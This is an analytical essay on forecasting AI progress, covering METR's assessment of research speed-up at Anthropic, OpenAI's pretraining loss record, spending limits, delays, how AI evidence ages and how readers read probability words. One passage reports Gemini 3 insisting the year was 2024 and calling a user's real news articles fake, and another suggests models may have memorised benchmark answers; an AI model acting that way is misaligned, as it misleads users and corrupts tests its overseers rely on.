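In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers forecast that AI companies would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this, estimating that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens and that companies would use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032. Their estimate of the stock grew because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and articles, and that models can be trained on the same text about four times with little loss.

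The first forecast failed. Its deadline has passed, and OpenAI's models improved faster at predicting text in 2026 than in any of the previous three years. The forecasters had counted only the kind of data that companies were using at the time. Engineers once made a similar mistake about chip printing.

The 2024 version could still prove right. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about an eighth of the estimated stock. If the largest datasets tripled every year, they would use up the rest by about 2027. But running out of text may matter less by then, because companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers pass a check. This requires a supply of good problems rather than more text.

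Companies can't keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning as fast as they did at first. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that they were increasing it about tenfold every few months, which was possible only because it had started as a tiny part of the total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow no faster than total compute, and he expected that to happen within a year or so. Epoch AI had traced the speed-up in test scores to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning, so some of that speed-up should fade. METR's figures up to November 2026 don't show it fading yet.

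### Efficiency gains and where they come from

Since May 2024, volunteers in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the time on the same hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. That is nearly sixfold a year, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for efficiency in general. Some of the gain comes from optimizing for particular chips, and contestants don't have to show that their methods work on a model thousands of times larger.

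Some companies also use compute much more efficiently than others. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model from China, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and it predicted text better than any open base model. The gap between the two companies shows how much the less efficient ones could still improve if compute stopped growing, though it doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

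Efficiency gains may already account for more of AI's progress than the usual calculations assume. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That upper limit is under five times the computation used to train GPT-4 more than three years earlier. Fourfold growth a year would have produced an increase of over 60 times. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of efficiency, since "most" may leave out Anthropic's largest models, and small models often learn from the output of large ones.

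The 44% in the earlier calculation would hold only if researchers kept finding better methods at the same pace after compute stopped growing. They probably wouldn't, because they test ideas by running experiments, which need compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of its models.

Some methods also improve efficiency only at large scale. In 2025, researchers at MIT led by Hans Gundlach tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and results from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute used, so it would stop growing if compute stayed fixed.

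Nobody knows how much of the efficiency trend would continue if compute stopped growing. If half of it (in logarithms) depended on growing compute, a compute freeze would leave 22% of the overall growth rate instead of 44%, and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 20 months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI's help with research could offset a slowdown in the other inputs. The most detailed evidence on this help comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, until October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's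 models for free.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. For forecasting the best AI available from any company, 1.4 is probably the better starting point.

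In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested one possible explanation for Claude Mythos's high scores: Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Such a jump would have brought forward progress that was coming anyway, and a slower period would have followed. However, METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which counts against this explanation.

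METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. METR calls the 80% very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the figure is best read as an informed guess by people who had seen a lot of data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". KSL also reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the speed-up.

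Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, some said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa makes a more careful estimate from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

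A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how 12 and 2 could both be right. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 12 and *p* = 55%, this comes to 2.0. Raising *s* to infinity would only bring it to 2.2, because the other 45% of the work would take as long as before. A fivefold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 80% of the work, however fast it is. So the thing to watch is how much of the research AI can do. METR was told that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon do more on its own.

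METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of ideas, data, or compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck. This is probably the study's most relevant finding for a forecast of 2027, but it is also one of the hardest to check. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR isn't confident in the conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

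### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind published its own assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and found no significant speed-up of its AI research. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but a person still had to edit the other 88%. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. The assessment drew on a survey of just 12 senior staff.

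DeepMind also keeps an index of Gemini's abilities based on 92 tests. Since April 1 it has risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. The report finds no significant speed-up because the difference isn't statistically significant. But the new rate is 1.3 times the old one, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, and with only about six months of data after April 1, an increase of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. "No significant speed-up" at Google and "about twice as fast" at Anthropic therefore differ less than they seem to.

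Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind credited this to more investment and computing power. Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin had made a similar claim in the same week as the October report.

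Google had released several more models by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke, so both accounts could be accurate for their dates. Each also suited its audience, since a safety report looks better if it rates the risk of runaway self-improvement as low, and an interview about catching up with rivals goes better if the technology is taking off. The report at least gives numbers, and six more months of data from the same index would show which account was more accurate.

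### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the score. An evaluator gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigns to the true next token, say "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in a text the model hasn't seen, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

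In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is the reverse of what steady growth in compute would produce. Loss usually follows a scaling law,

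*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is compute, *E* is a floor set by the randomness of the text, and *A* and α are constants. Each doubling of *C* removes the same percentage of the gap between *L* and *E*, so as the gap shrinks, each doubling takes off less. For loss to fall faster, either compute or efficiency has to grow faster, or something has to be wrong with the measurements.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration comes from the measurements, according to thezvi, who thinks this is possible but doubts it. OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Loss is an average per token, so if the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess. If they were 5% longer on average, loss would rise by about 0.045 with no change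 in the model, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. Early progress would then look slower than it was, and the later acceleration larger. But the new tokenizer can't explain the fall in loss within 2026, long after the switch. Microsoft has since scored one of its own models, MAI-2, on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scale does at least work for another company's model.

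A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers what may be the best explanation of the acceleration. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI had far more chips than its last successful run had needed, so it could quickly scale up several times. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

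If gw is right, 0.156 a year is a poor rate to extrapolate, because a backlog can be cleared only once. The average rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 around the summer of 2026 is about 0.045 a year, which is double the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, in under five months at 0.156 a year, or in 16 months at 0.045.

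Because the floor *E* is unknown, we can't say how big an advance any of these falls represents. If α is 0.15, a typical value in published scaling laws for text, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would take about 6 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.3, about 19 times with a floor of 0.5, and about 70 times with a floor of 0.6. Near the floor, the loss curve could flatten even during rapid progress.

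The opposite can happen too. On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss record, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on both loss and Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
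| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed while capability rose by 22 points, so people who thought in 2024 that pretraining had reached a limit were looking at only one input to AI progress. If pretraining slows again, a forecaster should check whether reinforcement learning is making up for it.

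### When money or permission runs out

A company can also stop scaling because it can't afford to continue, or because it or a government decides to slow down. Neither would be reflected in past capability scores, so no curve fitted to those scores could predict it.

Spending can't keep growing at the recent rate for long. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that investors are worried about the cost and the returns. If Alphabet doubled its spending every year, it would spend as much in 2027 as its entire 2025 revenue, and over $3 trillion in 2030, around a tenth of the American economy. AI revenue has grown fast enough so far to keep investors interested, but it would have to go on multiplying to support that spending.

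A halt in spending growth would show up at once in orders for chips and data centres, but only slowly in AI test scores. The world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. If buyers spent the same amount every year, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power than the year before (roughly the historical rate), the total would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. If efficiency kept tripling, progress would run at about three-quarters of its old rate in the first year and two-thirds in the third. METR's doubling time would go from 131 days to about 200, a change that would probably not be visible in two years of scores.

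If a financial crash made spending fall instead of level off, AI progress would slow more. But the chips would remain, and whoever bought them cheaply could keep training models. Progress would probably continue at a slower pace for a few years, with fewer companies, rather than end as forecasters often imagine.

Deliberate slowing has already begun, on a small scale. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work first. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. The article scorns both measures and points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the delay. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay to investors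 in its prospectus, where a false statement has legal consequences.

A six-week delay, about a third of a doubling time, would make the time horizon of Anthropic's next model roughly 20% shorter on any given date than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for a law that would slow progress more, by making every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If a company produced a new generation every six months and made no progress during a 90-day wait, each generation would take 50% longer, and a 131-day doubling time would become about 196 days. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working.

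Some proposals would limit how far AI can advance. Representative Ro Khanna has announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, according to iXBT. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits for pretraining loss, and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. If they set the first limit at 0.70, OpenAI could reach it within months at its recent pace, years before power or chips run out. But a limit on one input pushes companies towards the others. Kaplan notes that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, and could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

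Delays in releasing models can make progress appear to plateau on public charts when it hasn't. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, and METR's trend line uses release dates, so a four-month delay sets a model back almost a full doubling on that line. If companies held every model for four months, the line would shift later but keep its slope, whereas if each hold were longer than the last, the line would flatten even though the models inside the companies were improving as fast as ever.

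## How quickly information about AI goes out of date

A forecast of AI progress has to start from measurements, which are often old by the time anyone reads them. Researchers usually handle this with a caveat. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education*, for which two surgeons graded chatbots' answers to seven questions, warns that the chatbots' "performance could change over time". That doesn't tell a reader whether the scores are slightly out of date or useless, though for some measures we can estimate this.

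### How far off an old figure could be

If a quantity doubles every *d* months and the trend has held, a figure that is *t* months old is now too low by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

The table applies this to METR's time horizon, using three doubling times that have come out of METR's data.

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too low | 1.6 | 1.8 |
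| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 7 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 48 | 100 |

At the fastest rate, a year-old time horizon is about ten times too low. But if progress stopped on the day METR published the figure, it is still right. The figure alone doesn't show which has happened, so the estimate has to be a range that includes no change, and random variation raises the upper end. With a doubling time of 131 days and the volatility estimated from METR's scatter, a year's growth should fall between 2.5-fold and 19-fold if the trend doesn't break. Allowing for a halt lowers the bottom of that range to 1, meaning no growth. A horizon that was 5 hours a year ago could therefore be anywhere from 5 to about 95 hours today, with 35 as the best single guess.

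An estimate of the growth rate can go out of date too. The time horizon METR measured rose 7.5-fold in the year between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but with a seven-month doubling time it would have risen only 3.3-fold.

An old figure can stay accurate much longer for messier work. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon for its research tasks hardly changed between March and October 2026, so the March figure for dependable work on those tasks was still nearly right seven months later.

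How out of date a test result is depends on when the tested model came out, not on when the result was published. Unlike a forecast, this kind of estimate concerns something that already exists, so it is always worth checking whether somebody has measured it.

### Tests that aged at different speeds

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam went out of date within a year. In early 2025 its creators, Phan and colleagues, reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. Lee gives 13.4% for the same period, but that score comes from a model that could take only the questions without images. By December 2025 leading models scored between 25.2% and 41.0%, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

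The 74.2% that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November 2026 isn't directly comparable with those scores, because the model had tools such as web search. For Gemini 3 Pro, one of the December 2025 models, Google reported 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with them, so tools probably explain some, but not most, of the rise from 8% to 74%.

Scores on a test of business knowledge rose much less. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives four OpenAI models' scores on the same 615 questions. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 80.7%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 87.2%. Someone still relying on the older score after 11 months would have underestimated the newer model by only 6.5 points.

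Part of the reason is that scores near 100% have little room to rise. But that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the odds of a correct answer increased only 1.6-fold on the business test, compared with about fivefold on Humanity's Last Exam from early 2025 to April 2026 in Lee's figures. The business score also gives partial credit. When the graders counted only complete answers, the score rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4, over roughly two years. An old score can therefore badly understate how often AI gives complete answers, even if it is still a fairly accurate measure of whether AI gives useful ones.

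Scores can also seem stuck and then rise. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, surprised forecasters by stopping near 81% at the end of 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best models had reached 96–97% by July 2026. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the questions are faulty. If so, some of those passes are suspicious, and the models may have memorised answers. The test now looks likely to have a useful life of about two years, compared with roughly four for MMLU.

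A newer version of a product can do worse than the one before it. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer models made modest gains, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast range for one company's next model should therefore allow for a decline, even if a range for the best AI available needn't.

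### From the test to the reader

METR's chart is about as current as independent evidence gets, but it still lags new models by weeks or months. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and its update log shows longer delays. METR added GPT-5.2 eight weeks after OpenAI released it on December 11, 2025, and added Gemini 3 Pro 11 weeks after its release. In May 2026, METR still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the highest point on the chart didn't necessarily represent the best model available.

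Academic papers take much longer, because researchers have to run the tests, write up the results and get them through peer review. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) puts the typical time from submission to publication at about 180 days. If a team tests a one-month-old model and spends three months on the analysis and writing, the model will be about ten months old when the paper comes out, and other people may cite the paper for years.

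In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured the age of the AI models tested in 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days overall, 395 days for journal articles, and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. In 35 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor, and only three studies clearly reran any tests on a newer model.

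Iacono chose the studies for variety, not at random, so the numbers don't describe the whole field. They do show that a recent paper may cover only older models. Three of the preprints went online on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

### Why medical trials are further behind

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records and could work out the age of the newest model for about half of them. The average age rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. Some increase was inevitable because few old chatbots existed to test in 2023. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families, the average would have reached nearly 33 months.

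The most rigorous studies tested the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Half of the trials didn't specify the model version.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in trials to researchers' choice of model, not to slow research. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research.

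The data behind that argument can't rule out slow research as a large part of the problem, though the choice of model probably matters too, because some researchers do pick old ones. A trial that began with the newest ChatGPT in 2023 and was published in 2025 would count as a trial of a discontinued model, even though the model was current when the researchers chose it. Only 22 trials named a model family still in development, and the main analysis seems to assume that they used the family's latest version, which would make them all look current.

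Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the tests that were run on it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) classes a paper as rapidly outdated if the company withdraws the model within two years of the paper's publication. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem.

### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the gap in ability rather than time. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. Some of the gap comes from researchers using a company's cheaper model rather than an older one.

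The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or three months of progress. Researchers who record their dates may take more care to use good models, so the typical gap at testing could lie between the two figures. By publication, the gap had grown to 14.84 points, about a year of progress.

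Testing an old model matters little if a paper draws conclusions only about that model, but about half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. Papers with negative conclusions didn't use weaker models than papers with positive ones, so there is no sign here that sceptics chose weak models to get bad results.

The most current results come from the companies that make the models, and these results are also the least independent. In *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026), Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, says that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies, which is why slower, peer-reviewed studies are still needed. A reader can use a slower study to judge whether a company's method is sound, and the company's newer figures to see how much the scores have changed.

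### How long medical reviews last

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 medical systematic reviews, which combine the available studies of a treatment. They looked for new evidence important enough to require an update, such as a newly discovered harm or a change of at least 50% in the estimated effect. The median review went 5.5 years before needing an update, but 23% needed one within two years, and 7% already needed one when they were published.

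If METR's trend holds, the best time horizon grows by 50% in two to four months, depending on the doubling time. Reviews take much longer, an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. In that time the horizon would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, or twelvefold if it doubled every 131 days. A review can add studies that come out while it is under way, so it may not be quite that far behind.

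The comparison is a little unfair to AI research. Reviews of aspirin age as researchers learn more about the same drug, but new AI systems come out every few months, and figures for the best AI age mainly because a different system becomes the best. A review of how well GPT-4 reads X-rays could last as long as one about aspirin, but most readers want to know how well current AI reads them.

### Asking a language model about AI

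People who ask a chatbot about the state of AI can get an old answer without noticing. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 with training data up to October 2023, so it was already seven months out of date at release. It was still the most common main model in the early-2026 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor found.

A model's information can be out of date even at its training cutoff. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that Meta's Llama 2, whose training text ran into 2022, mostly answered time-sensitive questions with facts from around 2019. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events for years afterward, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. If so, much of what a model has learned about "the most advanced AI" would describe systems that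 were already old at its cutoff.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues estimate models' real cutoffs by testing them on recent events. They warn that a model may mix outdated facts into its answers when nobody has taken its cutoff into account. The evidence that models describe older AI systems as current is mostly anecdotal, but the same problem is easy to see with dates. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. With search switched off, the model kept answering that it was 2024 and called the news articles he showed it fake. It corrected itself once he turned search on.

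Search helps a lot with facts that somebody has published and dated. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on questions that required up-to-date knowledge. Adding search results to the prompt raised its accuracy from under 30% to over 75% under strict grading.

But a chatbot may not search if the question seems to have a well-known answer, and searching can't supply a test date that a paper leaves out. If a user asks what AI can do in medicine, the chatbot might find a 2026 paper that tested a model from 2024. It would then cite a recent paper for an outdated result, and the user would have no reason to doubt the answer.

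### Which statements last

Iacono suggests judging each claim's age separately, because one paper can contain some claims that will last for years and others that the next model will overturn. The table extends Iacono's categories.

| Kind of statement | How quickly it ages | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the best model" | Weeks to months | A competitor's release |
| The best score on a test | Months, until the test saturates | A better model or better tools |
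| "AI cannot do this" | Suddenly, at an unpredictable time | One clear success |
| A growth rate | About a year, recently | New results or a revised test |
| A product's price, speed or refusals | Whenever the company changes it | An update, often unannounced |
| Typical errors and their causes | Varies | A new kind of model or training |
| Effects on trust, learning or work | Often slowly | A product that people use differently |
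| A definition or mathematical result | Very slowly | A change in usage, or an error in the proof |
| "This model scored 40% on this test in May" | Hardly at all | A correction to the test or the analysis |

Rankings of AI models now go out of date quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months, Epoch AI found. Scores can also change a lot with a single update. Iacono cites OpenAI's reported gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four tests from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

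A claim that AI cannot do something is riskier than a score, because a single success makes it false, while a score of 40% is still roughly right after the best score rises to 45%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting such claims on every new model, and says that earlier models' failures are no evidence about what the next one cannot do. The advice is good, but the reasoning goes too far, since five generations of failure at a task are some evidence that the sixth will fail too. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which VentureBeat describes in *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, notes that models able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad "still can't reliably tell time".

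Explanations last longest when they don't depend on a particular model. For example, percentage scores will flatten near 100% for any system. But an explanation of why GPT-4 made a certain kind of mistake may not apply to a model trained differently, even if the mistake looks the same.

Dated observations are the safest, though they can change too. When METR revised its tasks, it lowered its estimates for GPT-4 years after the model's release and nearly halved the ratio of the upper limit to the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A dated figure therefore holds up best when the test version is given with it.

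Iacono proposes the categories but hasn't tested whether they predict which claims fail. Someone could test this with Shojania's method by collecting a few hundred statements about AI from a single month, sorting them by type, and counting how many of each type were still true after six months, a year and two years.

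## What readers take from probability words, ranges and charts

An up-to-date statement about AI can still mislead if readers take a different probability from it than the writer intended. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, but few of them were about AI.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, describes an experiment that randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. The survey ran in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than two years away. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but hardly changed their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). ScienceBlog reports that most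 people also kept their own view of when automation would affect them.

Menon and Zhang varied only the date. The evidence here on how people read probabilities, ranges and charts comes from climate, health and economic statistics, and some of it may not apply to AI.

### How likely is "likely"?

Some organisations give probability words official meanings. This table compares the main terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with those in ICD 203, the standard for US intelligence agencies.

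| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

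A 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 97% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Ordinary readers disagree even more. Some take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others 50%, according to Juanchich (2020).

Publishing a scale doesn't help much unless the numbers are next to the words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and best-guess probabilities they thought the writer meant. The researchers then divided the overlap between each volunteer's range and the official range by the total span of the two. If the official range is 5–20% and someone answers 1–15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span,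 an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best guess within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up showing the range | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up ever used it. The result for brackets is less impressive than it looks, because readers who saw the range only had to copy it, and nearly one in five best guesses still fell outside it. The experiment measured only what readers thought the authors meant. It didn't test whether readers believed it or would act on it.

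The IPCC's own scale did worse. Wintle and colleagues describe an American experiment by David Budescu and colleagues in which 21% of best guesses matched the scale when people saw only words, and 30% when they also saw ranges in brackets. The scale's overlapping ranges probably explain part of why it did worse.

Budescu's team later repeated the work in 24 countries. The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. If a writer means 95% and a reader understands 70%, the reader thinks the forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong, six times the 5% the writer meant.

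Readers don't always pull their estimates towards 50%, so choosing a stronger word is not a reliable fix. Wintle and colleagues' volunteers took "likely" to mean 73–75% on average, above the midpoint of the intelligence agencies' range. They also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely".

Organisations often avoid numbers because numbers can look falsely precise. Budescu (2016) proposed that IPCC authors use words and ranges together, and narrow the range when the data allow, for example to "likely (65–75%)". A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted the numbers at first but got used to them.

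### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can express the same probability but leave opposite impressions. "There is a chance of a flood" makes people think of reasons it might happen, while "a flood is unlikely" makes them think of reasons it might not. Psychologists call this the phrase's directionality.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, report eight experiments with 4,150 people. One compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" among 481 British residents. On average they put "unlikely" at 24% and "a small possibility" at 19%, so "unlikely" suggested a slightly *higher* chance. Its other effects went the opposite way:

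| Response | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a reason why a flood would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought a scientist using the phrase disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase to a sea-level rise that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

The last row shows a problem for anyone who publishes a range. If a forecaster calls an outcome near the top of the range "unlikely", many readers may think it is outside the range.

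In another of the experiments, 802 people read an IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. The average estimate was 42 when the projection described this as "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability", 62 for "a 10–33% probability" and only 40 for "likely" *not* to reach 3°C. People were about equally concerned whichever version they read.

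The wording had little or no effect on perceived agreement when projections were higher than participants expected. If most people expect less from AI than forecasters do, wording may matter less for AI forecasts than it did in the climate experiments.

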